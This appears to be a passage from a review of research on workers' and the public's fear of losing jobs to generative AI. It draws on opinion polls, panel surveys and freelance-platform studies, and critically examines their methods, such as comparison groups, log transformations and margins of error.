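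In Cohen's account of moral panic, the press helps to create public alarm. Dubèl and colleagues tested this by surveying the same Dutch adults repeatedly in 2023 and estimating how much news about ChatGPT each had seen. They multiplied the number of days a week a person used each news outlet by the number of articles about ChatGPT the outlet had published in the four weeks before the survey, and added up the results. To estimate exposure to positive or negative news, they also multiplied by the outlet's average tone:

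amount = sum of (*days* × *articles*)

tone = sum of (*days* × *articles* × *average tone*)

Suppose someone reads one newspaper five days a week and another two days a week. The first has published 10 articles with an average tone of −0.2, and the second has published 20 with an average of +0.1. The amount of coverage is 5 × 10 + 2 × 20 = 90, and the tone is −10 + 4 = −6, so this person has seen slightly more negative than positive coverage. Dubèl and colleagues took the logarithm of the amount so that a few very heavy readers would not dominate the results.

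News exposure helped people learn that ChatGPT existed. The share of respondents who had heard of it rose from 56 per cent in January and February to 88 per cent in September and October. Among those who had not yet heard of it, a statistical model predicted that 54 per cent of people with high news exposure would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45 per cent of people with low exposure.

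But exposure had no detectable effect on opinions. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated whether ChatGPT would make society worse or better. The average was slightly pessimistic, at 3.58 at the start and 3.59 at the end. In between, it dipped to 3.32 in March and April, around the release of GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause.

Dubèl and colleagues also report that people came to expect a smaller effect on society, but this finding depends on the method of analysis. On another seven-point scale, the average expected effect rose from 4.83 in the first survey to 5.17 in the second, and was 5.11 in the last. The decline appears in a model that compares each person's answer with their previous one. This model leaves out the first survey, and therefore the initial rise.

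The study is good evidence that the Dutch public did not panic about ChatGPT in general, but much weaker evidence about jobs. The researchers did not ask respondents about work, and a translator might expect ChatGPT to improve society and still fear for their own income. The number of people in the analysis also fell from 1,212 to 750 over the year. The exposure scores were based on usual reading habits, which people reported only at the start, so the scores could not show who had read which article. Dubèl and colleagues suggest that a panic might have come later, because earlier panics often concerned children, and few children were using ChatGPT yet.

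*Shifting Job Expectations in the Era of Generative AI Hype* draws on interviews with 15 journalists and 15 copywriters in Budapest in April and May 2023. Most had assumed that automation was a problem for manual workers until they heard about ChatGPT in the news. The coverage raised their expectations of what it could do, but trying it usually calmed them. "After I tried it, I wasn't as scared as I was before," one journalist said. Many dismissed the coverage as superficial clickbait, including journalists who criticised their own country's press.

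The interviewees' calm may have been misplaced. They tended to assume that ChatGPT's faults, especially its invented facts, would persist, although the newly released GPT-4 made fewer such errors. They also thought that AI mainly threatened junior staff, but none considered themselves junior, even those with less than four years' experience. The interviews suggest that direct experience can reduce alarm more than news coverage increases it, but they do not show that the alarm was unjustified.

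### Who spread the alarm

Some of the most prominent warnings about generative AI's effect on jobs, including Amodei's, came from the companies that make the software. Axios refers to "fear-based narratives coming from some AI leaders". In Cohen's classic case, by contrast, the Mods and Rockers had no reason to publicise the danger they supposedly posed.

Such a warning can also be an advertisement. If a company announces that its software will soon do the work of a junior analyst, it frightens junior analysts and tells their employers that the product is worth buying. However, the company may know more than outsiders about what its next model can do.

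AI companies seem to have supplied much of the enthusiasm in the news as well as some of the alarm. *Disappointment or hype?* found that articles were more positive when the only people quoted on an AI tool were its developers or sellers. The press releases in Xian and colleagues' collection also promoted products.

Other groups had their own reasons to spread alarming claims. Banks and consultancies publish forecasts partly to attract clients, and Goldman Sachs's figure of 300 million jobs was easy to put in a headline. The Hollywood unions that went on strike in 2023 wanted limits on AI in their contracts, and had more bargaining power if the public took the threat seriously. Some commentators warned of much more than job losses, such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who called AI an "alien intelligence" that might destroy civilisation. Sanguinetti and Palomo cite his warning as a typical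 example of AI anxiety.

Employers also added to the fear of AI by naming it as the reason for layoffs, perhaps even in cases where it had replaced nobody. Fortune (2026) reports that the forecasting firm Oxford Economics suspects some employers of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story". Investors may be happier to hear that a company is adopting AI than that its sales are weak.

None of these studies counted who made the claims about jobs, so how much each group contributed is unknown. Ryazanov and colleagues found that references to executives, politicians and other leaders became about 70 per cent more frequent, relative to other content, after ChatGPT's release. In 18 per cent of the warnings they identified, the description of the speaker included "AI", as it would for an "AI expert" or the head of an AI company. That figure is consistent with a large role for insiders, but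 it does not separate company executives from academics, or warnings about jobs from warnings about extinction.

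## Surveys of workers' fear of losing their jobs to AI

Many pollsters have asked people about their own work, which the Dutch study of news and opinion did not do. Their results differ widely, mostly because they ask different questions. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79 per cent of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country within ten years. But Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that in most of Gallup's surveys of employees since 2023, only 3 or 4 per cent thought it very likely that technology would eliminate their own job within five years.

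### Polls repeated since 2021

Since 2017 Gallup has asked American workers whether they worry that technology will make their job obsolete. Between 13 and 17 per cent said they did in surveys up to 2021, when the figure was 15 per cent. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* reports that the share had risen to 22 per cent by August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release. Nearly all of the increase came from workers with college degrees, among whom the share rose from 8 to 20 per cent. Among other workers it stayed at about 24 per cent. The five other job worries Gallup tracks, such as layoffs and pay cuts, did not rise significantly.

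In Axios' *New office lingo* (2023), Gallup's Lydia Saad called ChatGPT "the obvious catalyst" for workers' fear of losing their jobs to technology. Marketplace (2023) reported her account and called the episode a "mini-panic". But the fear lasted longer than it would in a moral panic. In August 2026, 27 per cent of U.S. workers had this fear, seven percentage points more than a year earlier, according to Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026).

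Gallup (2023) interviewed only 491 employed adults and Gallup (2026) only 507, so two polls of this size can easily differ by five points by chance. The seven-point rises are probably real, but the small dip between 2023 and 2025 may not be. The question also refers to technology in general, so a warehouse worker who answers yes may be thinking of robots.

Gallup's separate surveys of employees are much larger. *I don't need help* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) reports that 18 per cent of 23,717 workers surveyed in February 2026 thought new technology was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years, up from 15 per cent in 2025. The margin of error is 0.9 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the 18 per cent chose "somewhat likely" rather than "very likely".

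Every year since 2021, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked the broader question of how people feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023 and has hardly changed since. In Gallup's polls, by contrast, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026.

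### Own job, industry and country

*Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Bracha, Hagler and Tang, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, reports answers to questions added to a monthly US survey of about 1,300 household heads in December 2024 and December 2025. Respondents rated the statement "I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI" from 1 to 5, and those who chose 4 or 5 counted as worried. Their share rose from 5 per cent to just over 10 per cent in a year. Far more respondents, 60 per cent in the second survey, expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry.

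The next table compares these results with the American polls that ask about the whole country. All figures are percentages, and a dash means no figure is available.

| Question | Source | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own job: worried that technology will make it obsolete | Saad and Gallup | 15 | – | 22 | – | 20 | 27 |
| Own job: technology likely to eliminate it within five years | O'Brien and Sanders | – | – | – | – | 15 | 18 |
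| Own job: worried about losing it to AI | Bracha and colleagues | – | – | – | 5 | 10 | – |
| Own industry: AI will bring layoffs or fewer workers | Bracha and colleagues | – | – | – | – | 60 | – |
| Country: AI will reduce jobs within ten years | Gallup | – | – | 75 | 75 | 73 | 79 |
| Country: AI will lead to fewer jobs over twenty years | McClain and Park | – | – | – | 64 | – | 71 |

Since 2023, the share of people giving the pessimistic answer has risen by 3 to 7 percentage points on every repeated question, whether about their own jobs or the country. Worry about one's own job started from a much lower level, so it grew more in proportion. Young adults' expectations for the country changed most. The share of Americans under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent in Pew's surveys between 2024 and 2026, and from 62 to 75 per cent in Gallup's in a single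 year. Young adults had been less pessimistic than middle-aged people and have now nearly caught up.

Other polls also show more worry about jobs in general than about people's own jobs. In a Fox News poll of March 2026, about six in ten registered voters said AI would eliminate more jobs than it created over the next five years, but about seven in ten employed voters had little or no concern about their own jobs. eWeek's *New Poll Finds 7 in 10 Americans Fear AI Job Loss* reports that about seven in ten adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025 feared that AI would put people out of work permanently.

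In the Netherlands, 41 per cent of workers thought AI could do part of their job and 4 per cent expected it to take over the job completely, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Almost half of workers believe AI could do their job* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Three-quarters of Dutch adults fear AI will cause job losses, survey finds* (2026) reports that about 75 per cent of adults in the same survey expected AI to cause job losses.

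Statistics Netherlands found that 45 per cent of Dutch workers thought AI could do their job, and that "almost half" of this group were concerned. Dutch News' *Just 4% of the Dutch think AI will kill of their job* (2026) reports that 8 per cent of respondents were very concerned about AI's effect on their job and 40 per cent slightly worried. These figures add up to 48 per cent, so they may describe only the workers who thought AI could do their job. If so, about 22 per cent of all Dutch workers were concerned, and fewer than 4 per cent were very concerned.

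In a Pew survey of 37 countries, more people expected AI to cause job losses than job growth (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). The expectation of job losses was more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*).

People can expect national job losses and feel safe in their own jobs without contradicting themselves. If everyone in an industry of 1,000 workers expects AI to eliminate 100 of their jobs, all 1,000 would tell a pollster that jobs will disappear, but the average worker's own risk would be only 10 per cent. Some of the gap between the two views may still be wishful thinking. In trade, manufacturing and transport, 65 per cent of the Boston respondents expected AI to cut jobs in their industry, but only 3 per cent were worried about their own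 jobs.

The questions about the country as a whole are a poor test of whether the alarm was disproportionate. Someone who expects the United States to lose 50,000 jobs gives the same answer as someone who expects it to lose 50 million, and neither forecast can be checked for ten or twenty years. To compare fear with actual losses, researchers need to ask people to estimate their own risk over a short period.

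The wording of personal questions also affects the answers. A 2026 poll for the testing company ETS asked workers whether they feared becoming obsolete because they lacked needed skills, and 58 per cent said they did, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Workers Are Worried Their Skills Won't Keep Up* (2026). That is more than twice Gallup's 27 per cent, but workers can fall behind their colleagues without losing their jobs to a machine.

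### A one-in-five chance of losing a job to AI

Hartley and colleagues asked American workers how likely they thought it was, from 0 to 100 per cent, that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20 per cent. It was 25 per cent among workers who used generative AI in their job and 18 per cent among those who did not.

The typical worker's estimate was well below the average. Among those who did not use AI at work, 53 per cent put their risk below 5 per cent. If those answers averaged 2 per cent, the other 47 per cent of workers must have averaged about 36 per cent for the overall average to be 18. Some of the high answers may be guesses, since people sometimes say "50 per cent" when they have no idea.

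Most of the survey's 25,146 respondents, who took part in six quarterly waves, never answered this question. Hartley and colleagues left it out of the first wave, and in the next four they asked only people who used AI at work. They asked both users and non-users only in March 2026, so the 20 per cent average for all workers depends on that one wave, or about 4,200 people if the waves were of equal size. Even then, they did not ask people who had never heard of generative AI. Those people presumably feared it least, so that figure is probably a slight overestimate.

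To judge whether 20 per cent is high, Hartley and colleagues compare it with the risk of losing a job for any reason, but they are inconsistent about that risk. They first give the actual rate as 16 per cent in *one* year, then conclude that workers' fear of AI slightly exceeds the rate for *two* years. If 16 per cent of workers lost a job each year and everyone faced the same risk, the share who lost one within two years would be

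1 − (1 − 0.16)² = 0.29

or 29 per cent. The real share would be lower, because some people lose jobs repeatedly while others never do. The paper also reports that about 1.1 per cent of employed people become unemployed each month, which on the same assumption gives 23 per cent over two years.

On these figures, workers thought their chance of losing their job to AI was somewhat lower than the normal chance of losing a job for any reason. That is still a very pessimistic forecast. If the March 2026 respondents were right on average, about one in five would lose a job to AI by March 2028. The normal rate of job loss would nearly double, unless many of those people would have lost their jobs anyway.

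### Whether job losses matched the fear

Hartley and colleagues then used difference-in-differences to test whether occupations more exposed to AI had done worse since ChatGPT's release. They compared 85 groups of occupations, using job advertisements up to February 2025 and a government household survey up to November 2025. They predicted each occupation's AI use from the exposure scores in *GPTs are GPTs* instead of using the actual figures, because firms that are already cutting costs may push their staff to adopt AI.

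In occupations where predicted AI use was 10 percentage points higher, job advertisements fell by 2.7 per cent relative to other occupations, and the share of workers who became unemployed each month rose by 0.14 percentage points. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero, and Hartley and colleagues conclude that the fears "are not borne out".

This conclusion is stronger than the estimates justify. The margins of error include a fall of up to about 8 per cent in advertisements and a rise of up to about 0.37 percentage points in the monthly rate of becoming unemployed. A rise that large would increase the usual rate of 1.1 per cent by a third and, over two years, add roughly nine job losses for every hundred workers.

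Difference-in-differences estimates how much worse exposed occupations did than others, so these results should be compared with the extra risk that exposed workers saw, not with the 20 per cent figure. Workers in more exposed occupations gave an average of 21 per cent, and those in less exposed ones gave 16 per cent. That five-point gap over two years is about 0.2 points a month, which is close to the central estimate of 0.14 and well within the margin of error. The comparison is rough, because predicted AI use in the two groups may not differ by exactly 10 points, but the employment data cannot show that exposed workers exaggerated their extra risk.

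The result for job advertisements also depends on how researchers measure exposure to AI. When Hartley and colleagues used a score from Anthropic instead, advertisements fell by a statistically significant 11 per cent for every 10 points of predicted use. They reasonably distrust this result because Anthropic's score comes largely from observed use of AI, which may be highest where employers were already under pressure to save on labour. Even with Anthropic's score, the rise in unemployment was not statistically significant.

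Finally, the fears had not yet had time to come true. The workers who answered in March 2026 were forecasting the two years to March 2028, but the employment data stop in 2025. Even the AI users who answered in early 2025 were forecasting to early 2027. Hartley and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether workers have foreseen future losses or misread their own experience. Their data do count against a large wave of layoffs by late 2025, but most of their respondents were making forecasts that extended beyond then.

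### Whether using AI makes people more afraid

The journalists and copywriters interviewed in Budapest in 2023 mostly became calmer after they tried ChatGPT, but in later surveys, people who use AI more are usually more afraid of it. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, workers' estimates of the risk of losing a job to AI were 3.2 points higher for each extra ten hours a week they used it at work, even among workers of similar age and education in the same broad occupation. In most of Gallup's surveys since 2023, people who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to think their job was very likely to disappear. Among Dutch workers, 56 per cent of those who used AI at work thought it could do some or all of their job, compared with 37 per cent of non-users, according to Digital Watch's *AI sparks worry over job loss and skill decline*.

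The fears of exposed workers may have changed as well. Pew Research Center's *Workers’ views on the risk of AI to their jobs* (2023) found that people in highly exposed industries were less worried than others. Only 11 per cent of information and technology workers thought AI would hurt them more than help them over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of all workers. Pew had conducted the survey by April 2023, when few people had used a chatbot at work. By 2026 both Gallup and Hartley and colleagues found more fear in exposed occupations. The questions differed, and someone can expect AI to help them on balance and still see a risk of losing their job. But the software also improved a great deal in those three years, and more workers had seen it do their own tasks.

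Bracha and colleagues asked people who had some contact with AI at work whether it made them feel more productive. They estimated that fear of job loss was most common among people whose answers fell in the middle, after allowing for differences in income, age, education, industry and other characteristics.

| "I feel more productive" since AI arrived | Share of respondents | Worried about losing their job to AI | Facing new, unmanageable expectations |
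|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 47% | 6.4% | 2% |
| Neutral | 21% | 21.2% | 19% |
| Strongly agree | 6% | 6.1% | 9% |

Bracha and colleagues suggest that the first group has jobs where AI is hard to use, so it poses little threat to them. The neutral group has begun to hand tasks to AI but has gained little from it, while employers may already expect more. The last group has become more valuable to its employers and feels safer.

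This explanation is plausible, but confidence could also produce part of the pattern, since confident people may report both high productivity and a secure job. The most productive group is also small. Six per cent of 1,300 people is 78, and the analysis excluded anyone without a job or without experience of AI.

The Boston results are hard to fully reconcile with the finding that fear rises with use. Many heavy users may gain only moderately from AI, which would place them in the anxious middle. But the people who felt most productive had also handed the most tasks to AI, so heavy reliance on it does not always go with fear.

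Fear of losing a job to AI also seems to vary with what people use AI for. Hartley and colleagues divided AI users into a more fearful half and a less fearful half. The more fearful half more often used it for programming (17 per cent, compared with 13) and for designing technology, and less often for writing (34 per cent, compared with 49). The researchers think that AI feels more like a replacement than an assistant when it does the technical core of someone's job, rather than a task like drafting a letter.

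This does not mean that professional writers felt safe, because most people who use AI for writing have some other occupation, such as law. Lawyers and judicial clerks who used AI put their risk at 10.9 per cent. Marketing agents, whose work depends more on writing, put it at 38.4 per cent, though the survey included only 14 of them. Software developers and programmers who used AI gave an average of 26.4 per cent, hardly more than the 25 per cent for all users.

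Employers can apparently reduce this fear. Makridis found that frequent AI users were much less likely to expect to lose their jobs if they felt respected or thought their organisation cared about their wellbeing. Gallup sells advice on management, so it has an interest in this finding. Workers who feel respected may also be right that their employer is less likely to replace them.

### What worried workers do

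Because Gallup surveyed the same employees repeatedly, Makridis could compare each worker at times of more and less fear. When people thought their job was at least somewhat likely to disappear, they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another one. They were also less satisfied and engaged at work and reported more burnout, though these differences were fairly small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

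Comparing people with themselves rules out anxious personalities as the explanation for the results, but not a common cause that changes over time. For example, a company's announced budget cuts may make its staff unhappy, prompt them to look for other work and lead them to expect technology to take their jobs.

Some workers are thinking about changing careers. In the Boston surveys, the share who worried about losing their job or pay, or who were considering other work because they could not adapt to AI, rose from about 11 to 18 per cent in a year. O'Brien and Sanders describe Scott Segal, a 53-year-old social worker in Virginia who uses AI regularly and expects it to replace him. He has planned a business that would escort patients between medical appointments, and has been asking chatbots how to save for retirement. Many others find it hard to retrain. In the poll for ETS, 68 per cent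 said they had difficulty covering the cost of learning new skills, and 63 per cent struggled to find the time.

Fear could also affect spending. Hartley and colleagues cite earlier research in which workers changed their spending in response to the risk of a layoff alone. If people respond to AI in the same way, even unfounded fear could reduce sales and put other people out of work. But that research was about layoffs in general, and a worker who says in a questionnaire that they have a 20 per cent chance of losing their job to AI may not believe it firmly enough to postpone buying a car.

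Wage demands may also depend on confidence. An estimated 14 per cent of the Boston respondents who felt most productive with AI said it had made them more likely to ask for a raise, compared with 3.1 per cent of the anxious neutral group. Fear of AI could therefore hold down pay even where nobody loses a job, although Bracha and colleagues measured intentions, not wages.

Relatively few people seem to avoid AI because they fear for their jobs. Among workers who did not use the AI tools their employers provided, 46 per cent preferred to keep working as they always had and about four in ten had ethical objections, while fewer cited fear of replacement.

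The fear has grown alongside distrust of how businesses use AI, which brings it somewhat closer to the hostility that a moral panic requires. The share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31 per cent in 2025 to 27 per cent in 2026. Among adults under 30, the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 per cent. This age group also became much more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but Gallup did not report whether the same people held both views.

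## Studies of freelance platforms

Many employees who told pollsters in 2025 and 2026 that AI might take their job were predicting losses that had not had time to appear. Freelancers found out much sooner whether AI would reduce demand for their work. On websites such as Upwork and Fiverr, clients hire freelancers to write articles, translate contracts or build websites. Several research teams found that demand for some of this work fell within months of ChatGPT's release. They agree that writers and translators lost work, but disagree about how much, and about whether programmers and designers lost any.

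### Why freelance markets reacted first

Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, by the team behind one of the platform studies, gives the short contracts and narrow, well-defined jobs on freelance platforms as reasons to look for AI's effects there first. A client who buys one product description at a time can paste the next request into ChatGPT, look at the result and decide not to post the job. A company that employs a copywriter has to end a contract before it can save the salary, and the copywriter probably also attends meetings and answers clients' emails, which the first version of ChatGPT could not take over.

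Platforms also record every post, bid and payment, so researchers can follow a market week by week. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call such by-products of online activity "digital trace data" and value them because they often cover a whole market as events unfold. Most of the studies apply difference-in-differences to these records, so their percentages show how much worse one kind of freelancer did than another.

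### Writing and image work

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared freelancers who sold writing, proofreading and copy-editing with those in occupations that ChatGPT affected less. After ChatGPT's release, the writers' monthly jobs fell by 2 per cent and their monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent relative to the others. After OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, jobs for designers, image editors and artists fell by 2.1 per cent and their earnings by 5.2 per cent. Similar losses in a different group at a different date make it less likely that something other than AI caused both. The losses were still growing when the data ended.

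Hui and colleagues compared freelancers by past earnings, success rates, hourly rates and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, and found no sign that better freelancers lost less. If anything they lost more, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. ChatGPT may have helped weaker writers catch up, as it did in Noy and Zhang's experiment. It may also have mattered that better freelancers charged more and did not cut their prices much, or that freelancers who rarely found work before ChatGPT had little to lose.

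*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) counted clients' job posts instead of freelancers' jobs, using 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21 per cent relative to posts for data entry, audio and video work. Posts for writing fell by 30 per cent, software, app and web development by 21 per cent, and engineering by 10 per cent. After the image generators arrived, posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17 per cent relative to the same comparison group. The declines after ChatGPT were larger for types of work that people often googled together with "ChatGPT", which is further evidence that AI was the cause.

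Given the time that ChatGPT saved in Noy and Zhang's experiment, customers would have had to order much more writing to keep writers' total hours from falling, but on this platform they ordered less.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, studied freelancers' behaviour as well as clients'. They sorted 1.6 million jobs, posted between September 2021 and August 2023, into 1,082 small markets according to the skills required. Using the exposure ranking by Felten and colleagues, they then compared markets close to a language model's abilities with the rest. In the exposed markets:

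- job posts fell by 22.1 per cent
- freelancers' bids fell by 16.8 per cent
- the value of completed transactions fell by 31.5 per cent
- the average number of bids per job rose by about 14 per cent

Clients cut back at once, but freelancers withdrew only gradually, so those who stayed faced more competition. Liu and colleagues suggest that many kept bidding because AI had made the work quicker, so even a smaller chance of winning a job was worth the effort. Demirci and colleagues also found that competition increased as job posts declined.

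These two studies probably describe the same platform. Neither names it, but they cover nearly the same period, and the posts carried 2,712 different skill tags in one study and 2,719 in the other. Their agreement on a fall of about a fifth is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems. Their results differ on image generators, for which Liu and colleagues found no significant effect.

### Programming work

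Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, found that web developers gained from ChatGPT while translators lost. They used data from a platform with freelancers and clients in more than 180 countries, and compared May to October 2022 with January to October 2023. They matched translators and web developers with similar freelancers in construction design, a field where ChatGPT was of little use. Relative to this group, translators took 9 per cent fewer jobs and earned 30 per cent less, while web developers took 6 per cent more jobs and earned 66 per cent more.

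The size of these effects is uncertain. When the team used a different method to build the comparison group, translators' earnings fell by about 15 per cent and web developers' rose by about 23 per cent.

Results from eleven other markets that the team compared with construction design cast doubt even on the gain for web developers. Photographers took 24 per cent more jobs relative to construction designers, and marketing and brand specialists 21 per cent more. Qiao and colleagues attribute such gains to higher productivity, but ChatGPT could not take photographs. Construction design may instead have declined for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, perhaps because higher interest rates slowed building. If it had shrunk by 10 per cent, web developers would appear to have gained 11 per cent even if their amount of work had not changed, and translators would have lost more than the study estimates.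 The finding that translators did worse than web developers is therefore more reliable than the finding that web developers gained.

Liu and colleagues found that posts for programming jobs fell about as much as posts for other AI-exposed work, but bids fell much less. The number of new freelancers did not explain the difference, so existing freelancers must have moved into programming. Programming paid better, at an average of $345 per job compared with $239 for other jobs, and ChatGPT could now write code for people who had never learned to.

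The freelancers who moved into programming were mostly successful already. Among those with a perfect rating, the programming content of the jobs they bid for rose by 7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points among the others. Freelancers who kept relying on work exposed to AI lost 20.8 per cent of their monthly income from the platform, while those who switched had no significant loss. Some of that difference may reflect ability, because people who can learn to program might have coped better even without switching.

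### The inflection-point model

Qiao and colleagues proposed a model to explain how the same software could help one occupation and harm another. In it, AI saves freelancers effort but also lets clients do without them. The model works as follows:

1. A fixed number of identical freelancers, *n*, sell the same service. AI can do a share *a* of the tasks in each job, where *a* runs from 0 to 1.
2. Without AI, a job costs the freelancer an amount *c* in time and effort. With AI it costs (1 − *a*)*c*.
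3. Clients pay a price of *S*(*a*) − *b* × (total jobs). The term *S*(*a*) is the market's potential, which shrinks as AI improves because more clients use it instead of hiring. The number *b* measures how quickly the price falls when freelancers offer more work.
4. Each freelancer chooses the number of jobs that brings the most profit, given what the others do. Economists call this Cournot competition. Each freelancer then does (*S*(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c*) / (*b*(*n* + 1)) jobs.
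5. A small improvement in AI therefore increases jobs and profit if it saves more in cost than it removes from the market's potential. Qiao and colleagues assume that clients switch to AI slowly at first and then faster, so at some point the balance reverses. They call this the inflection point.

In a hypothetical market, four freelancers each have a cost of $40 a job without AI, *b* is 1, and *S*(*a*) is 100 − 50*a*². The inflection point is then at *a* = 0.4, when AI can do 40 per cent of the tasks.

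| Share of tasks AI can do | Cost of a job | Price of a job | Jobs per freelancer | Profit per freelancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40 | $52.00 | 12 | $144 |
| 0.4 | $24 | $37.60 | 13.6 | $185 |
| 0.8 | $8 | $20.00 | 12 | $144 |
| 1 | $0 | $10.00 | 10 | $100 |

The price falls from the start. In this example, each freelancer's earnings also drop, from $624 to $511 by the inflection point, and profit rises only because the work takes much less effort. In the model, earnings therefore need not rise before the inflection point, although web developers' earnings apparently did.

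### Testing the model against better AI

In the model, an occupation can go from gaining work to losing it as AI improves, but never the reverse. Qiao and colleagues tested this by separating the effect of GPT-4, released in March 2023, from that of the original ChatGPT. Writers and translators lost jobs after both releases. Web developers gained after the first and hardly changed after the second. Information security specialists took about 11 per cent more jobs after the first release, then 6 per cent fewer after GPT-4. None of the thirteen markets lost work after ChatGPT and regained it after GPT-4.

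This is weak support, because only the three markets that had lost work after ChatGPT could have broken the rule. If work in each had been equally likely to rise or fall after GPT-4, it would have fallen in all three one time in eight. The three markets were also closely related: translation, writing, and language tutoring and interpreting. The model is hard to refute in general, because it can explain any first gain or loss by placing the occupation before or after its inflection point. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot predict where that point lies.

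AI has since become far better at programming, which should have pushed web development towards or past its inflection point. The later evidence is only anecdotal. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025. One web developer said demand was still high. Another said clients often built 60 to 70 per cent of a project with AI, got stuck and then needed a fairly senior developer. That suggests developers get less work per project, but perhaps also get projects that clients would never have started without AI. A proper test would repeat the comparison of thirteen markets with data from 2025 and 2026.

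The model also leaves out newcomers. Liu and colleagues found that many freelancers moved into programming. In the invented market, adding one freelancer to the four at the inflection point would be enough to cancel the gain, since each would then do 11.3 jobs, fewer than the 12 they did before AI. An occupation can therefore get worse for the people in it while AI is still making them more productive.

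### Substitutable and complementary skills

*Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) grouped freelance jobs by whether ChatGPT could substitute for the skills involved, complemented them or left them unaffected. Demand for substitutable skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 per cent relative to the trend expected without ChatGPT. Demand for machine-learning programming grew by 24 per cent, and demand for people who could build AI chatbots nearly tripled. This growth is the reinstatement effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, in which technology creates new kinds of work, but a market that triples from a small base may still be small, and the new work gave little help to translators who could not program.

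Among jobs requiring the substitutable skills, those lasting one to three weeks declined most. Longer jobs probably require more knowledge of the client's business, which the client would have to explain to a chatbot every time. Stephany (2026) similarly argues in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* that freelancers who sell standardised services are struggling more than those who sell complex expertise.

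Demand for novices generally fell even in the complementary fields, which seems to conflict with Hui and colleagues' finding about top-rated writers. Qiao and colleagues also found that experienced translators lost more work than inexperienced ones. These findings can all be true because they concern different kinds of work. When a chatbot writes acceptable text, a client has less reason to pay extra for a better writer, but a client who wants a machine-learning system still needs someone who can tell whether it works.

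### Why the estimates differ so much

Estimates of the decline in writing work range from 2 to 50 per cent. The table compares the four studies that used difference-in-differences.

| Study | What it counted | Comparison group | Writing and translation | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Jobs per freelancer | Less affected occupations | −2% | – |
| Qiao and colleagues | Jobs per freelancer | Construction designers | −8% writing, −9% translation | +6% web development |
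| Demirci and colleagues | Job posts | Data entry, audio and video | −30% writing | −21% software, app and web |
| Liu and colleagues | Job posts | Less exposed markets | −22% for all exposed work | About the same |

The low figures are for jobs per freelancer, and the high ones are for posts in a whole market. For example, 50 writers might share 100 jobs a month, or two each. If the market shrinks to 75 jobs and ten writers leave, the remaining 40 have almost 1.9 jobs each. Total jobs have fallen by 25 per cent, but jobs per writer have fallen by only 6 per cent. Hui and colleagues had data only on freelancers whose profiles were still active in April 2023, so their results omit those who had closed their accounts. Qiao and colleagues measured writing in both ways on the same platform and found that jobs per writer fell by 8 per cent, while total completed hirings fell by 24 per cent.

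The 2 per cent figure is also low because of how Hui and colleagues calculated it. Economists often analyse logarithms, but most freelancers start no new job in most months, and zero has no logarithm. The team therefore used a similar formula that turns 0 into 0 and 1 into 0.88. If the number of freelancers who start one job in a month falls from 12 in every 100 to 10.8, jobs fall by 10 per cent, but the average transformed value falls by only 0.011, which a researcher would report as about 1 per cent. Hui and colleagues separately found that a writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by about 10 per cent, which is probably a better guide to the loss.

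The same problem makes the size of the fall in earnings reported by Qiao and colleagues unreliable, though not its direction. They also took logarithms of data with many zeros, presumably after adding 1 to each value. If 6 in every 100 freelancers lose a month's earnings of $300, this method gives a fall of 29 per cent when earnings are counted in dollars and 46 per cent when they are counted in cents.

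The choice of comparison group matters almost as much. On the logarithmic scale that Demirci and colleagues used, average posts for writing fell by 0.49 after ChatGPT's release. Data entry fell by 0.24 and audio and video by 0.07 each, an average of 0.13 for the comparison group. The difference of 0.36 converts to a fall of 30 per cent:

1 − e^(−0.36) = 0.30

The estimated fall in writing is 22 per cent when compared with data entry alone and 34 per cent when compared with only audio and video. The estimated effect on engineering is zero when compared with data entry and 16 per cent when compared with audio and video. ChatGPT can help with some data entry, so the higher figures may be more accurate.

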